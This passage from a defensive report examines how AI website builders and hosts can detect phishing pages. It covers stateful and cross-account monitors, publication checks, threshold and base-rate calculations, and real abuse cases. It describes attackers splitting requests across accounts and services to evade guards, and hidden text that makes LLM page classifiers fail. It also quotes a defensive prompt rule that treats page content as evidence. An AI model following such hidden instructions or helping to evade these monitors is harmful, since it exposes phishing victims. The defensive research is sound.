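3. A second model reads those requests together, from the most to the least suspicious, and looks for a pattern of misuse.
4. If the second model labels the user harmful, the service refuses the account's later requests.

The researchers tried two models in the third step. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard, AUC rose from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 on users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Since the general-purpose model did worse on single requests but much better on sets of thirty, a builder should choose the model for this step by how well it classifies a set of requests. A high share of harmless traffic still weakens both the window and the buffer.

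Part of the gain comes from having more requests to judge, because several requests hold more evidence than one however a guard combines them. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC on single requests is 0.76. Adding up the scores of five independent requests would then separate five harmful ones from five harmless ones with an AUC of about 0.94. The harmful users in the test also sent harmless requests, so 0.94 was not achievable there. Still, a plain sum of the stored scores might do nearly as well as the second model, and it takes almost no effort to try.

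The test also does not show that the second model can recognise parts of the same task. As described, the simulation does not tie a user's harmful steps to a single question, so the model could succeed by noticing that a user asked many suspicious things. To detect phishing requests made in parts, it would need to notice that a layout, a password field and a destination would together make one page.

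The buffer's precision is also discouraging. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of flagged users were harmful. (The paper's table labels the other 81% to 87% as the false positive rate, but they are one minus precision.) Precision hardly changed with the amount of harmless traffic, or when recall rose to 99%. It would also stay flat if a guard flagged everybody, because it would equal the share of harmful users in the sample. Brown and colleagues don't report that share. The buffer ranks users fairly well, but these figures don't show that it has a usable threshold at high recall.

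### A developer and a phisher with the same buffer

The invented example below shortens both designs to four requests. A phisher and a freelance web developer with several clients each use one account to send eight requests, every one in a new conversation. For simplicity, requests in the same row have the same score.

| | Developer | Phisher | Score | In the window | In the buffer |
|---:|---|---|---:|---|---|
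| 1 | Banner in a bank's colours, for a race it sponsors | Page layout in the bank's colours | 0.30 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Password field for a bowling club | Password field | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| 3 | The club's fixture list | Travel plans | 0.02 | No | No |
| 4 | One-time code field for a shop | One-time code field | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Where the shop's order form sends its data | Where the form sends its data | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
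| 6 | The shop's returns policy | A recipe | 0.02 | Yes | No |
| 7 | Photo gallery for the club | A birthday message | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 8 | The shop's newsletter | A letter to a landlord | 0.02 | Yes | No |

By the eighth request, only the form's destination remains in the phisher's window. The buffer has a clear advantage because it still holds all four parts of the page.

The developer's buffer holds the same four parts, although they belong to three unrelated websites and no phishing page exists. The second model can clear the developer if the stored text mentions the club and the shop. Often the text doesn't mention them, because people name the site at the start of a conversation and then just ask for "a password field". Because the buffer keeps only the most suspicious requests, it also tends to discard those that would show these were separate, ordinary projects, such as the requests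 for the fixture list and the returns policy, which scored too low to stay.

Storing a short description of the surrounding conversation with each request would fix much of this. The description would show the second model that the password field was for a bowling club. A developer hired by the bank to build its real sign-in page would still need separate verification, since all four of the developer's requests would concern the bank.

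The buffer also puts long-standing customers at a disadvantage. If 1% of a developer's honest requests look suspicious, the developer will have sent about 30 such requests after 3,000, enough to fill the buffer. Brown and colleagues' test couldn't show this effect because its simulated histories stopped at 400 requests. A builder can limit the effect by letting entries expire or by comparing each account with others that send a similar amount of web-development work.

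### When one person uses several accounts

Both designs assume that a provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable account. Brown and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but they argue that this takes effort, may require different means of payment or identification, and can create unusual patterns that the provider might detect. They suggest that providers could make disposable accounts harder to obtain, perhaps based on the rules that require banks to verify their customers.

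Stricter identity checks would probably stop many casual offenders, but they are less reliable against phishers, who collect other people's personal and card details and may use them to pass the checks. They also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or card, and they attach a legal name to everything a customer types, including questions about health or debt. A provider could reduce both problems by asking for proof of identity only when somebody requests a page that imitates a named organisation.

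A provider that can't rely on accounts to link requests can try to link them by content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, from some of the same researchers as the buffer study, describes a monitor that does this across accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers and groups it with similar requests. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form one attack. About 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay.

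The monitor's recall of over 80% on cyberattack campaigns came from a test with ten times as much harmless traffic as harmful. With a hundred times as much, its recall fell to 65.8%, and it refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. This advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a public service may have far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

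*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) links requests without using account information. It uses a small language model trained to give similar lists of numbers to steps that serve the same harmful goal, even if the steps concern different subjects, and very different lists to harmless requests. A copy of the model without this training first checks whether a new request nearly repeats an older one. If it does, TwinGate reuses the earlier decision. Otherwise, it compares the request's list with those of all earlier requests and blocks the request if any is close enough. In the paper's tests, TwinGate blocked at least one step of more than 76% of harmful goals while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

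These results did not hold in a harder test. Sun and colleagues later studied accounts that a service can't link, comparing steps towards 91 harmful programming tasks with 11,393 honest requests for the same functions. They allowed a guard to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. At their chosen thresholds, neither TwinGate nor an adapted version of the clustering monitor stopped any of the tasks. TwinGate settings that met only the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

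Both guards had looked much better when tested against general chat and coding traffic, which contains few requests that closely resemble the harmful steps. Phishing pages are more like the harder test, because almost all the requests in a cluster about password fields would come from honest developers.

Sun and colleagues also derive the price of stopping an attack when honest and harmful requests for the same function are indistinguishable. For one task and one attempt, the lowest success rate that any guard can achieve is:

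max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matching honest requests that the service blocks per attack, and D is the number of honest requests that match the least common necessary part. Suppose 200 honest developers ask for the least common necessary part of a phishing page for every phisher who does. To halve the phishers' success, the service would have to turn away 100 of those developers per phisher.

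Blocking affects fewer honest requests if account history separates honest users from attackers. Sun and colleagues simulated a rule that blocked requests for one necessary part when they came from an unfamiliar account. When honest requests came from familiar accounts, the rule stopped every attack and blocked about 0.8% of honest requests. When honest users also arrived through new accounts, it blocked 17.5% of honest requests. The rule's advantage shrank once attackers could try again, so account age can help decide when to ask for verification but shouldn't replace it.

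### Privacy, retention and suspended users

A guard that links conversations can only use what the provider has kept, and providers keep very different amounts. According to The Stack, Anthropic's updated terms of 28 August 2025 provide for keeping consumers' data for five years unless they opt out of its use in training. Business customers have separate terms. Google notes that some model providers offer zero data retention for particular models to customers they approve. A user-level guard would have no stored history to use for those customers.

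A few weeks of history should be enough to detect most phishing projects, although a patient attacker could wait longer. The people who built pages for Saha Roy and colleagues needed roughly a dozen prompts each, which fits within a day or two of work, so keeping years of transcripts would be excessive. The provider also doesn't need to keep the full text. The buffer holds only 30 requests per account, and a list of organisations, data types and destinations would take up even less space.

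Smaller records still pose a privacy problem, because a buffer selects the requests that look worst out of context. If the buffer leaks or a reviewer reads it carelessly, a security trainer or a novelist may look like a criminal. Customers should know that the record exists and how long the provider keeps it, and a reviewer deciding a case should be able to open the original conversations if the provider still has them.

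Mistakes also do more harm at the account level. Wrongly refusing a prompt interrupts one task, while wrongly suspending an account can cut a freelancer off from every client's project or stop a whole agency that shares a login. Because the buffer has low precision, its flag should lead to a closer review or a request for proof. Meanwhile, the service can withhold the part that would complete the suspected page and let the customer's other work continue. When a reviewer clears a customer, the service also has to mark the relevant requests as resolved, or the same 30 entries will trigger the next alarm.

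### Steps sent to different services

All of these methods are limited to one company's records. If a customer gets the layout from one provider and the form from another, neither provider's records will contain a phishing page, even if they are complete and accurate. People already use several models for one project. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had identified a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI found signs of misuse in its own part of that work, but a provider asked only for a style sheet or a password field may find none.

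A provider cannot tell from its own record of requests whether somebody later combines the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that no score or summary calculated from that record can show this.

Providers could pool their records, but they would need a common way to identify customers, and a person's questions to every chatbot would end up in one place. That seems far too great a loss of privacy for the sake of catching phishing pages. They could more reasonably share details of confirmed cases, such as the addresses to which known phishing pages send passwords. This would help when a phisher reuses an address, but not when the address is new. If a phisher divides the steps among several companies' chatbots, the first complete copy of the page may be on the phisher's own computer, and the first company able to inspect it may be the one that hosts the site.

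## Checking the finished page before it is published

A phishing page that impersonates a bank has to show victims the bank's name and a password field together, whether the phisher requested the parts in one conversation, through several accounts or from different companies' chatbots. The company that hosts the site can therefore check the brand, the fields and where the form sends the data on one page.

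A guard at publication can check the finished page, whereas a conversation guard has to predict what the customer is building. In the earlier example, the freelance developer's requests got the same scores as the phisher's, but the developer's finished page has a form under a bowling club's name and the phisher's has one under a bank's. The bank's own developers would still produce the same page as the phisher, so they need separate verification here too.

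### From the rendered page to a decision

A service can check a page in six steps:

1. Render the page. The service opens it in an isolated browser, lets its scripts run, and keeps a screenshot along with the resulting HTML. The source files alone aren't enough, because a script may add the form only when the page loads. The service should open every page of the site, since the sign-in form is often one click away from the front page.
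2. Identify the brand. A classifier looks for an organisation's name or logo and judges whether the page presents itself as that organisation or only mentions it.
3. Compare the brand with the web address or the verified owner. A copy of a bank's sign-in page is legitimate on the bank's own domain, or if the customer has proved that the bank approved it.
4. Find the fields that ask for secrets, such as passwords, one-time codes and card details. The guard should go by the label that visitors read as well as the field's type in the code.
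5. Find out where the data goes. The service reads the code, submits invented credentials and records every connection the page attempts, without letting any of them out of the test environment. If it also hosts the site's server code, it has to test that too, because a server can receive a password and pass it on.
6. Decide whether to publish the page, hold it or block it.

The following table applies these steps to some invented pages.

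| Page | Verified for the brand | Secrets requested | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling club's sign-in page | No outside brand | Password | The site's own server | Publish |
| Review of a bank's app | No | None | None | Publish |
| Shop's contact form | No outside brand | None | Messaging service | Publish |
| Bank's sign-in page | Yes | Password | The bank's server | Publish |
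| Copy of a bank's sign-in page | No | Password | The site's own server | Hold and ask for proof |
| Unbranded sign-in page | No outside brand | Password | Messaging service | Hold for review |
| Copy of a bank's sign-in page | No | Password and one-time code | Messaging service | Block and review the account |

The fifth row will cause the most arguments with customers. Students often copy a famous page to practise web design, and an agency may be pitching a design to a bank. The service could publish such a page with its form disabled, so that a student can still include it in a portfolio but a phisher can't use it.

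A password form can also look like phishing when it only keeps outsiders off a site. In *Report*, antonbelousov (2023) complained about a login form on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and small web applications. The user had already logged in to the platform and thought the form was meant to steal Hugging Face passwords. The application's owner replied that the form only restricted access, and invited the user to read the source code. The fifth step could settle such a dispute, because a form that only restricts access has no reason to send the password to an outside address.

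### Matching a brand to its domain

Comparing a page's apparent brand with its web address is an old way to detect phishing. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) describes how detectors that use this method have changed. Phishpedia, from 2021, finds the logo on a page and looks it up in a fixed list of brands. If the logo belongs to a listed brand but the page isn't on one of that brand's domains, Phishpedia flags it. Such a detector can't recognise a brand that isn't on its list.

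PhishLLM, from 2024, uses a language model instead of a fixed list of organisations. The model interprets the page's context and looks for an attempt to collect credentials. It can recognise far more organisations than anyone would enter by hand, but its information about them can be wrong or out of date. A bank may have changed its domain since the model's training, and the model may never have learned the address of a small credit union.

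InjectDefuser, which Koide and colleagues built in 2026, combines a model with a list of brands and their genuine domains. It takes likely brand names from the page's title and summary fields, looks up their domains in the list, and adds those domains to the model's prompt. The model then compares them with the page's actual domain. The researchers made the list optional because it helps only while someone keeps it complete and current. A service that uses this method should also search the screenshot's text for brand names, since a page's title may not identify the brand.

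InjectDefuser also splits the web address into its parts before the model reads it. An address can begin with a bank's name even though someone else owns the domain, and separating the parts makes this easier to detect.

A mismatch between a page's brand and its domain is strong evidence of phishing on the open web, where a real bank's sign-in page is almost always on the bank's own domain. It means much less at a website builder that puts every new site on the builder's own domain, because an honest agency's draft and a phisher's page both show a mismatch. The service needs proof of ownership instead. It can ask the customer to add a code to the public settings of the bank's domain, which only someone who controls the domain can do.

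### The preview, before there is a domain

Website builders show customers a preview as they work, often days before the customers choose a domain. At that stage the service can already render the page, identify the brand, find the fields that ask for secrets and test the form. It lacks only the final address, so it shouldn't count a mismatch between the brand and the builder's temporary address against the customer.

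It is safest to let only the customer's account open the preview, and to stop the preview's form from sending secrets to outside addresses. An honest developer can then finish the layout without interruption, and the service can ask for proof of ownership as soon as a known brand and a password field appear together. An agency would have several days to get its client to change the domain's settings, instead of learning about the requirement on launch day.

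A preview that anyone with the link can open is already published, because a phisher could send that link to victims without ever pressing the publish button. The full check should therefore run before the service creates a public link. It should run again when the customer connects a new domain or changes the page, since a page that passed the first check could later gain a form.

The form's destination may also be blank at first. Ji and colleagues found that 13 of the 64 phishing kits they examined had only a placeholder where the phisher would enter an address. Testing such a page in preview would not show where the passwords will go, so the guard has to test it again once the customer fills in the address.

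### What generated phishing pages look like to a detector

The check depends on how well a guard can recognise the brand. In their October 2026 study, Ji and colleagues also searched screenshots of the generated pages and the 64 kits for brand names and logos, and ran Phishpedia on the screenshots.

| | Generated pages | Phishing kits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brand name in the visible text | 84.4% | 90.6% |
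| Brand logo recognised | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| Flagged by Phishpedia | 15.5% | 53.1% |
| Worked from form to collected password | 38.7% | 57.8% |

Models usually reproduced the brand's name but not its logo. Phishing kits often include the brand's own image files, while a model has to draw the logo in code and mostly fails. The missing logos explain much of Phishpedia's poor result. It flagged 86.5% of GPT-4.1's Amazon pages, most of which had a recognisable logo, but only 1% of Llama 3.2's, which almost never had one.

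The logo figures are probably too low, because the recognition software most likely couldn't recognise the logo of Wells Fargo, one of the four imitated brands. It didn't find that logo on any page, including the 19 Wells Fargo kits, yet Phishpedia, which also relies on logos, matched 9 of those kits. Excluding Wells Fargo, the software found logos on 60% of the kits and roughly 24% of the generated pages, assuming each of the four brands supplied about a quarter of the generated pages. The gap between names and logos remains large, so a guard that checks only logos would miss most generated pages.

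Brand names are easier to find but also appear on many legitimate pages, such as on a PayPal payment button. Ji and colleagues recommend flagging brand text that appears with a sign-in or payment form. A shop's checkout page would often trigger that rule, so the guard also has to check whether the page is presented as the brand's own. A brand name in the main heading above a password field is much stronger evidence of impersonation than one on a button.

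#### Human ratings and broken forms

Sixty-one people rated how closely the generated pages resembled the real ones, from 1 for no similarity to 5 for nearly identical, and the average was 2.02. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.05 and Gemini 2.94, while every uncensored model averaged below 1.90. A detector that looks for close copies of a real page would therefore miss many generated ones, and lowering its similarity threshold would flag more legitimate sign-in pages. A detector would do better to look for the brand's name, a request for secrets and a suspicious destination, since none of these depends on a close copy.

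The rating is weaker evidence that visitors would notice the fraud. Participants saw the imitation next to the real page, which a victim would not, and they judged resemblance rather than whether they would enter a password. The researchers also chose examples from each level of apparent quality, so the 2.02 rating isn't an estimate for a typical generated page.

The shares of working pages and working kits come from somewhat different tests. The researchers tested pages by looking for a saved password, and kits by checking the address that would receive one. The 13 kits with a placeholder for that address count as not working, though a phisher would only have had to fill it in. Of the other 51 kits, 37 worked, or 73%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 (79.1%) still did better than that, and Gemini (70.9%) did nearly as well.

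A guard should require verification for a page that imitates a brand and asks for a password, even if submitting the form does nothing. If the guard flagged a page only when a test password reached its destination, it would pass the 61.3% of generated pages that didn't work, and the customer could repair them afterwards.

#### Length and style

Generated pages are short enough for a language model to read in full. Their HTML averaged between 199 and 811 tokens, depending on the model that wrote it. The kits averaged 28,551 tokens, although one kit of 962,950 accounts for more than half of the total. These counts exclude scripts, which a guard must also read to find where the data goes.

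Ji and colleagues also suggest using a page's style as evidence that a model wrote it. Models tend to specify spacing and borders but omit the fonts and line heights that companies set for their own forms. This could help an email filter that sees pages from many sources. It would do little for a website builder, because the builder already knows that a model wrote the page, and its honest customers use the same models and get pages in the same style.

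### Pages that mislead the detector

A guard that uses a language model to read pages has a weakness that simpler software doesn't, because the phisher controls the text the model reads. In tests by Koide and colleagues, text that visitors were unlikely to notice made four models with a simple prompt misjudge or fail to process between 39.9% and 84.7% of 2,000 phishing pages.

InjectDefuser combines three defences against this:

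- The prompt marks where the page's content begins and ends, using identifiers that an attacker can't predict. It tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence and never as instructions, and to disregard any purpose the page claims for itself, such as staff training.
- The list of genuine domains gives the model outside evidence to set against the page's claims.
- A separate program checks that the model's answer has the required form. It repairs small errors and treats larger ones as possible signs of manipulation.

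The next table gives the results with a simple prompt and with InjectDefuser. The researchers made the test pages themselves. They also added hidden text to 25 real phishing pages, producing 225 versions, and measured false alarms on 250 ordinary websites without hidden text.

| Model | Failures on test pages | Failures on real phishing pages | Honest sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% / 0.3% | 52.0% / 8.9% | 1.6% / 1.2% |
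| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% / 26.1% | 70.2% / 25.8% | 5.2% / 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% / 36.7% | 67.1% / 20.4% | 6.5% / 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% / 61.7% | 77.8% / 48.0% | 2.0% / 3.6% |

The defences helped every model, but only GPT-5 became reliable, and it still failed on about 20 of the 225 real pages. With InjectDefuser, Gemma also flagged a quarter of the legitimate sites, which makes its improvement less impressive. All four models had classified the pages correctly before the researchers added the hidden text, so that text caused the failures.

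A more detailed prompt could not replace the defences. With thorough instructions for inspecting a page but without InjectDefuser, GPT-5's failure rate on the test pages fell to 10.1%, while Grok's rose to 76.2%. Koide and colleagues tested the three defences only together, so a builder who wants to leave one out would have to measure the effect.

InjectDefuser is fast and cheap enough to run before publication. With GPT-5, a check took 14.65 seconds on average, including 3.08 seconds for the defences. That delay would be irritating at every prompt but hardly matters when a customer publishes a site. The defences added about $0.00072 to the cost of each check, or slightly more with the list of domains.

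The study counts a refusal or an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, because either can stop an automated system. A publication check can avoid part of this harm by holding any page for which the model gives no usable answer. It can also use ordinary software to compare domains, since that software doesn't follow instructions hidden in the text.

Hidden text can still disrupt a model's answers when its task is narrower. Koide and colleagues asked the four models only to name the brand on 40 test pages, or to judge whether a page required credentials. Hidden text disrupted 2.5% to 12.5% of the brand answers and 2.5% to 25% of the credential answers.

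These attacks may still be rare. The researchers looked for them on real phishing sites and found no clear examples. A preview could be harder to judge than the pages in their experiment, which all had a meaningless domain that made them look suspicious. A preview has no final address, so the model has to rely more on the claims on the page.

### Abuse on Hugging Face and v0

Phishers have already used website builders that also host the finished pages. On 16 October 2026, the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Aikido's malware scanner had flagged a file with a fake login screen, and an AI agent then helped its staff search for more. Of these pages, 29 showed signs of having been made with DeepSite, a tool on Hugging Face that turns written descriptions into published websites.

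The small set of pages imitated 28 brands, including Microsoft, PayPal and Netflix, so a check limited to a handful of banks and technology companies would have missed many of them. The prompts that Aikido found were in six languages, so a guard that reads only English prompts would also have had trouble. One fake Microsoft login took about 90 minutes of prompting, which would have given a guard time to examine many versions of the page.

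Aikido found that most of the pages had been online for months, 23 of them for more than a year and another 16 for between six and twelve months. It told Hugging Face about them the same day, and by 29 October none was publicly accessible. Before Aikido's report, nobody had removed these pages, even though Hugging Face could have inspected them at any time. Their ages don't show that they were stealing passwords all that time, and Aikido had no data on visitors.

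v0 is a website generator from the hosting company Vercel. In May 2026, the security company Cofense reported a number of phishing campaigns that used it, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Spot Uptick in Use of Vercel for Phishing Campaigns*. They included imitations of Microsoft sign-in pages and fake job advertisements from companies such as Adidas and Ferrari. Cofense gives no count of pages that would show how common the abuse is, and it sells protection against phishing.

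Cofense considered the pages almost flawless, while those in the study by Ji and colleagues had an average rating of 2.02. Both assessments could be right, because the study included many weak models and didn't let anyone edit the code, whereas a v0 customer can keep asking for improvements until the page looks convincing. Cofense also saw pages that criminals had chosen to use, presumably after discarding their failures. Copies in real attacks are therefore likely to be better than the study's average suggests.

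Vercel's hosting makes it easy for a phisher to replace a page after a takedown, so removing pages one at a time won't achieve much if the same account can publish again within minutes. Vercel should keep a fingerprint of each confirmed phishing page and the address that received its data, and compare new sites with both. It should also review the account's other sites. It could also block password fields from using its connection to the messaging service Telegram.

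### What a rule on destinations would have caught

Aikido recommends that platforms look for pages that collect logins and forward them to messaging services. Of its 42 pages, 25 sent their data to Telegram, 11 to Discord, and six to online form services, which collect responses on behalf of a website. A rule against sending secrets to Telegram or Discord would have caught at most 36 of the 42 pages (86%). A rule that also covered form services could have caught all 42.

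The rule must apply only to pages with a field for a secret, such as a password or card number, because many honest contact forms also alert their owner through a messaging service. Honest sites probably have little reason to send a customer's secrets that way, so the rule should cause few false alarms. Aikido's pages can't be used to check this because they were all phishing pages, so a service should test the rule on its existing honest sites before using it to block anything.

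The 86% recall may be an overestimate. It is based on only 42 pages, so even if they were a random sample of phishing pages on the platform, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The sample probably wasn't random, because Aikido's agent may have searched partly for code that sends data to messaging services, and so found a larger share of the pages containing it. If the agent found every page that used Telegram or Discord but only one in five of the rest, there were actually 30 other pages instead of six, and the rule would have caught 36 of 66, or 55%.

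The sample also comes from a single platform. A phisher who publishes a page without server code needs an outside service to receive the passwords, and a free messaging account is convenient. A phisher with their own server doesn't need the messaging account. Lanka Business Online's *Kaspersky discovers new corporate phishing technique using popular AI web development platform* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found phishing pages on Tencent EdgeOne Pages, another service that generates and hosts websites. These pages sent passwords to a server the attackers controlled. Kaspersky counted more than 8,000 emails that used the method in 30 days.

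A rule limited to Telegram and Discord would have missed those pages, and a brand check might have too. The senders posed as the recipient's own corporate email support, and the page had little on it besides fields for a name, an email address and a password, so it could easily pass for an ordinary registration form.

A stricter rule would hold any page that sends a password outside its own site, unless the destination is a known sign-in provider or a server whose ownership the customer has proved. This would catch the pages that Kaspersky found, but it would also stop developers who run their own servers until they had verified them. That is a reasonable request when the account is new, because proving control of a server takes a competent developer a few minutes. For established customers, the service could apply it only to new destinations. (Whether phishers would simply change destinations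 or tools is a separate question.)

A test login can provide further evidence. A working membership site accepts a newly registered user's correct password and rejects a wrong one. A phishing page has no accounts behind it, so it usually treats every password alike. An unfinished legitimate site may do the same, so this result should lead to a question for the customer rather than a block.

### Code that leaves the service

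None of these checks helps if the customer copies the code and publishes it through another company. Someone who uses an ordinary chatbot has the code as soon as the reply appears, so the only way to intervene earlier is to check the reply as it streams. A website builder has more control, because it can inspect the assembled project before letting the customer download it. As with a preview, it would have to do this without a final address to compare.

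Many people choose a builder because they can take their code elsewhere, so withholding every download until the customer proves ownership would be too strict. The builder could require proof only for projects that combine a known brand with fields for secrets, though unbranded sign-in pages could still be downloaded without it.

The new host can still run the same check on the imported page. Of the 42 pages on Hugging Face, 13 showed no signs of DeepSite, so some of them may have come from other tools or been coded by hand. A host that checked only pages from its own generator would have missed them. Hosting companies therefore need to check pages even if they offer no AI tools.

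### Pages assembled in the visitor's browser

Some websites send the browser little more than a script that builds the page. This is a normal way to write web applications, so a nearly empty HTML file isn't suspicious. But a guard that reads only the stored files may miss a brand name and password field that visitors see. Rendering the page before checking it solves this when the project contains everything the script needs.

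Checking the finished page doesn't fully solve the problem when the page's script fetches content from another company's server. The owner of that server can change the content after the check without altering anything the host stores, so later visitors could receive a page the host never approved.

The simplest countermeasure is to require new accounts to store their scripts and page content with the project. The host can make exceptions for widely used outside services, such as maps and payment forms. Some honest developers will need other services, which the host could approve after a review.

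The host can also send each page with a content security policy, which tells the browser where the page may load scripts from and where it may send form data. If the policy lists only the addresses that the check approved, the browser will stop a form from later sending passwords to any other address. The policy doesn't stop a page from linking to a phishing page on another site, so the host still has to check where the page's links lead.

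Repeating the same test on an unchanged page will usually produce the same answer, so the host should render a page again when its outside content changes, when it connects to a new address, or when the host improves its rules. It also helps to make some visits at irregular times and from ordinary internet connections, and to compare the results with the approved version. If a new password field has appeared, the host can disable the form while a reviewer looks at the page.

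## Setting the threshold and testing the guard

Every guard described so far produces a score or a verdict, and someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies action. The right threshold depends on how rare phishing is, how often the guard checks the same customer, and what happens to a customer after a flag.

### From base rate to precision

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N conversations, the guard correctly flags N × π × r and wrongly flags N × (1 − π) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

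precision = π r / (π r + (1 − π) f)

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are phishing projects. Its guard has 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate, about the same as the prefix classifier that Saha Roy and colleagues tested. The guard flags 96 of the phishing conversations and 3,996 of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 42 honest conversations for every phishing one. Its precision is therefore 96 out of 4,092, or about 2.3%. In the original test, similar error rates gave a precision of 96% because half of the test cases were phishing.

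If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the guard would wrongly flag about 100 honest conversations and its precision would be about 49%. The next table shows the same calculation for other base rates, with recall fixed at 96%.

| Phishing conversations per 100,000 | Precision at 4% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 19.5% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 49.0% |
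| 10 | 0.2% | 8.8% |

A stricter threshold also lets more phishers through, so recall would fall below 96%. If reaching 0.1% cut recall to 50%, precision would be 33% and half the phishers would get their pages.

An operator can also start from the precision it wants, P, and solve for the false positive rate:

f = π r (1 − P) / (P (1 − π))

At a base rate of 0.1% and 96% recall, 50% precision requires a false positive rate of 0.096%, and 90% precision requires a rate of about 0.011%, or roughly one false alarm per 9,000 honest conversations.

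Published precision figures also need adjusting for the base rate of harmful cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee misconduct from its early steps, adjusts its results to a base rate of 8%, taken from studies of general chat. At that rate, Qwen3-8B-Instruct had a precision of 44.5% and missed 31.8% of the harmful cases, which implies a false positive rate of about 7.4%. If one case in a thousand were harmful, the same model's precision would be 0.9%.

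Few services know their base rate for phishing pages, and the number of flags is a poor guide to it. In the example, the guard flags 4.09% of all conversations. From that figure, an operator would infer a base rate of 0.1% if they assumed a false positive rate of 4.0%, but 0.21% if they assumed 3.9%. Reviewing a random sample of the flagged conversations is more reliable because it measures precision directly. Recall is harder to measure in live traffic. Only four of the 95,908 conversations that pass come from phishers, so a reviewer would have to read about 24,000 to find one. In practice, operators have to measure recall on a purpose-built test set.

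### Repeated checks on the same customer

The 4% in this example applies to one check per conversation. A sequence-aware guard checks again at every prompt, and each check is another chance to flag an honest customer. If six checks were independent, the share of honest conversations flagged at least once would be:

1 − 0.96⁶ ≈ 0.22

The guard would wrongly flag about 21,700 of the 99,900 honest conversations, so its precision would be below 0.5% even if it caught every phisher. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per check, six independent checks would flag about 0.6% of honest conversations.

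In practice, the checks are not independent, because each prefix contains all the earlier ones. If a bank's name raised the score at the second prompt, it is still in the text at the sixth. A guard that wrongly flags a conversation once will therefore tend to flag it again, which doesn't increase the number of conversations wrongly flagged. The total share wrongly flagged would stay at 4% if the guard flagged the same conversations at all six checks, and would reach 24% if it flagged different ones each time. We can't tell from the per-check rate alone where in that range a guard falls.

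An operator can find out by replaying complete honest conversations and counting each one as a false alarm if any check flags it. *SentGuard* (2026), a guard that reads a model's reply sentence by sentence, uses this rule for its "streaming false positive rate". The same replay can set the threshold:

1. Run the guard on every prefix of each honest conversation, as the live service would.
2. Record only the highest score in each conversation.
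3. Choose the threshold that 0.1% of these highest scores reach.
4. Measure the result again on honest conversations that played no part in the choice.

This accounts for the correlation without modeling it. The last step matters because a threshold tends to fit the data it was chosen on better than new data. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how often monitors built on one model raised their first alarm at the right time. Choosing the thresholds on separate conversations lowered that share by about 12 percentage points on average.

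Some guards answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and give no score on which to set a threshold. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard to a local language context, gets a score from the probability such a guard assigned to the first token of its answer. An operator with access to these probabilities can then set and adjust a threshold.

Even a low false-alarm rate per conversation adds up over months of use. A web developer who starts 50 conversations a month has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that month if the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations, and an 87% chance if it wrongly flags 4%, assuming the conversations are independent. The risk is probably higher for developers who build sign-in pages and lower for everybody else, so an operator should also report how many honest customers the guard flags each month.

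### How many honest conversations a test needs

Establishing a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless cases, or 0.42%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.3%. If 0.1% of cases were harmful and the guard caught 96% of them, that range would mean that between 4% and 90% of the cases it flagged were harmful, so the test can't show whether such a guard would be usable against rare misuse.

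If a guard flags none of 3,000 legitimate conversations, an operator can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If it flags 10 of 10,000, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. The conversations should be a representative sample of ordinary traffic, so few of them will involve a bank's sign-in page.

Recall can be measured with fewer cases. If a guard catches 288 of 300 phishing conversations, its true recall on conversations of that kind is probably between 93% and 98%. Results for small groups are much less certain. If the guard catches 48 of 50 phishing conversations in one language, its true recall in that language could be anywhere from 86% to 99%.

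### What to put in the test set

Testers can measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, but it contains too few hard cases to show where a guard fails. They have to add hard cases on purpose and report those results separately.

| Part of the test set | What it contains | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Honest near-misses | Sign-in pages by the brand's own developers, authorised phishing training, questions about spotting fake pages | A guard that reacts to the subject |
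| Harmless-looking steps | Phishing projects in which people find every step innocent, each paired with an honest project | A guard that needs one openly suspicious prompt |
| New sources | Conversations by people and models that supplied no training data | A guard that has learned a style of writing |
| Other languages | Conversations by native speakers, including switches of language halfway | Protection that works only in English |
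| Long conversations | Projects beyond the guard's input limit, with unrelated requests in between | A guard that loses the beginning or the thread |

#### Near-misses

The near-misses should include people who write about phishing as well as people who build sign-in pages, because the labelling models that Mishra and colleagues used often flagged defensive questions. If a bank's developers have the same conversation as a phisher would, the guard should flag it, and the test should check whether the service lets the developers through once they prove who they are.

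#### Steps that look harmless

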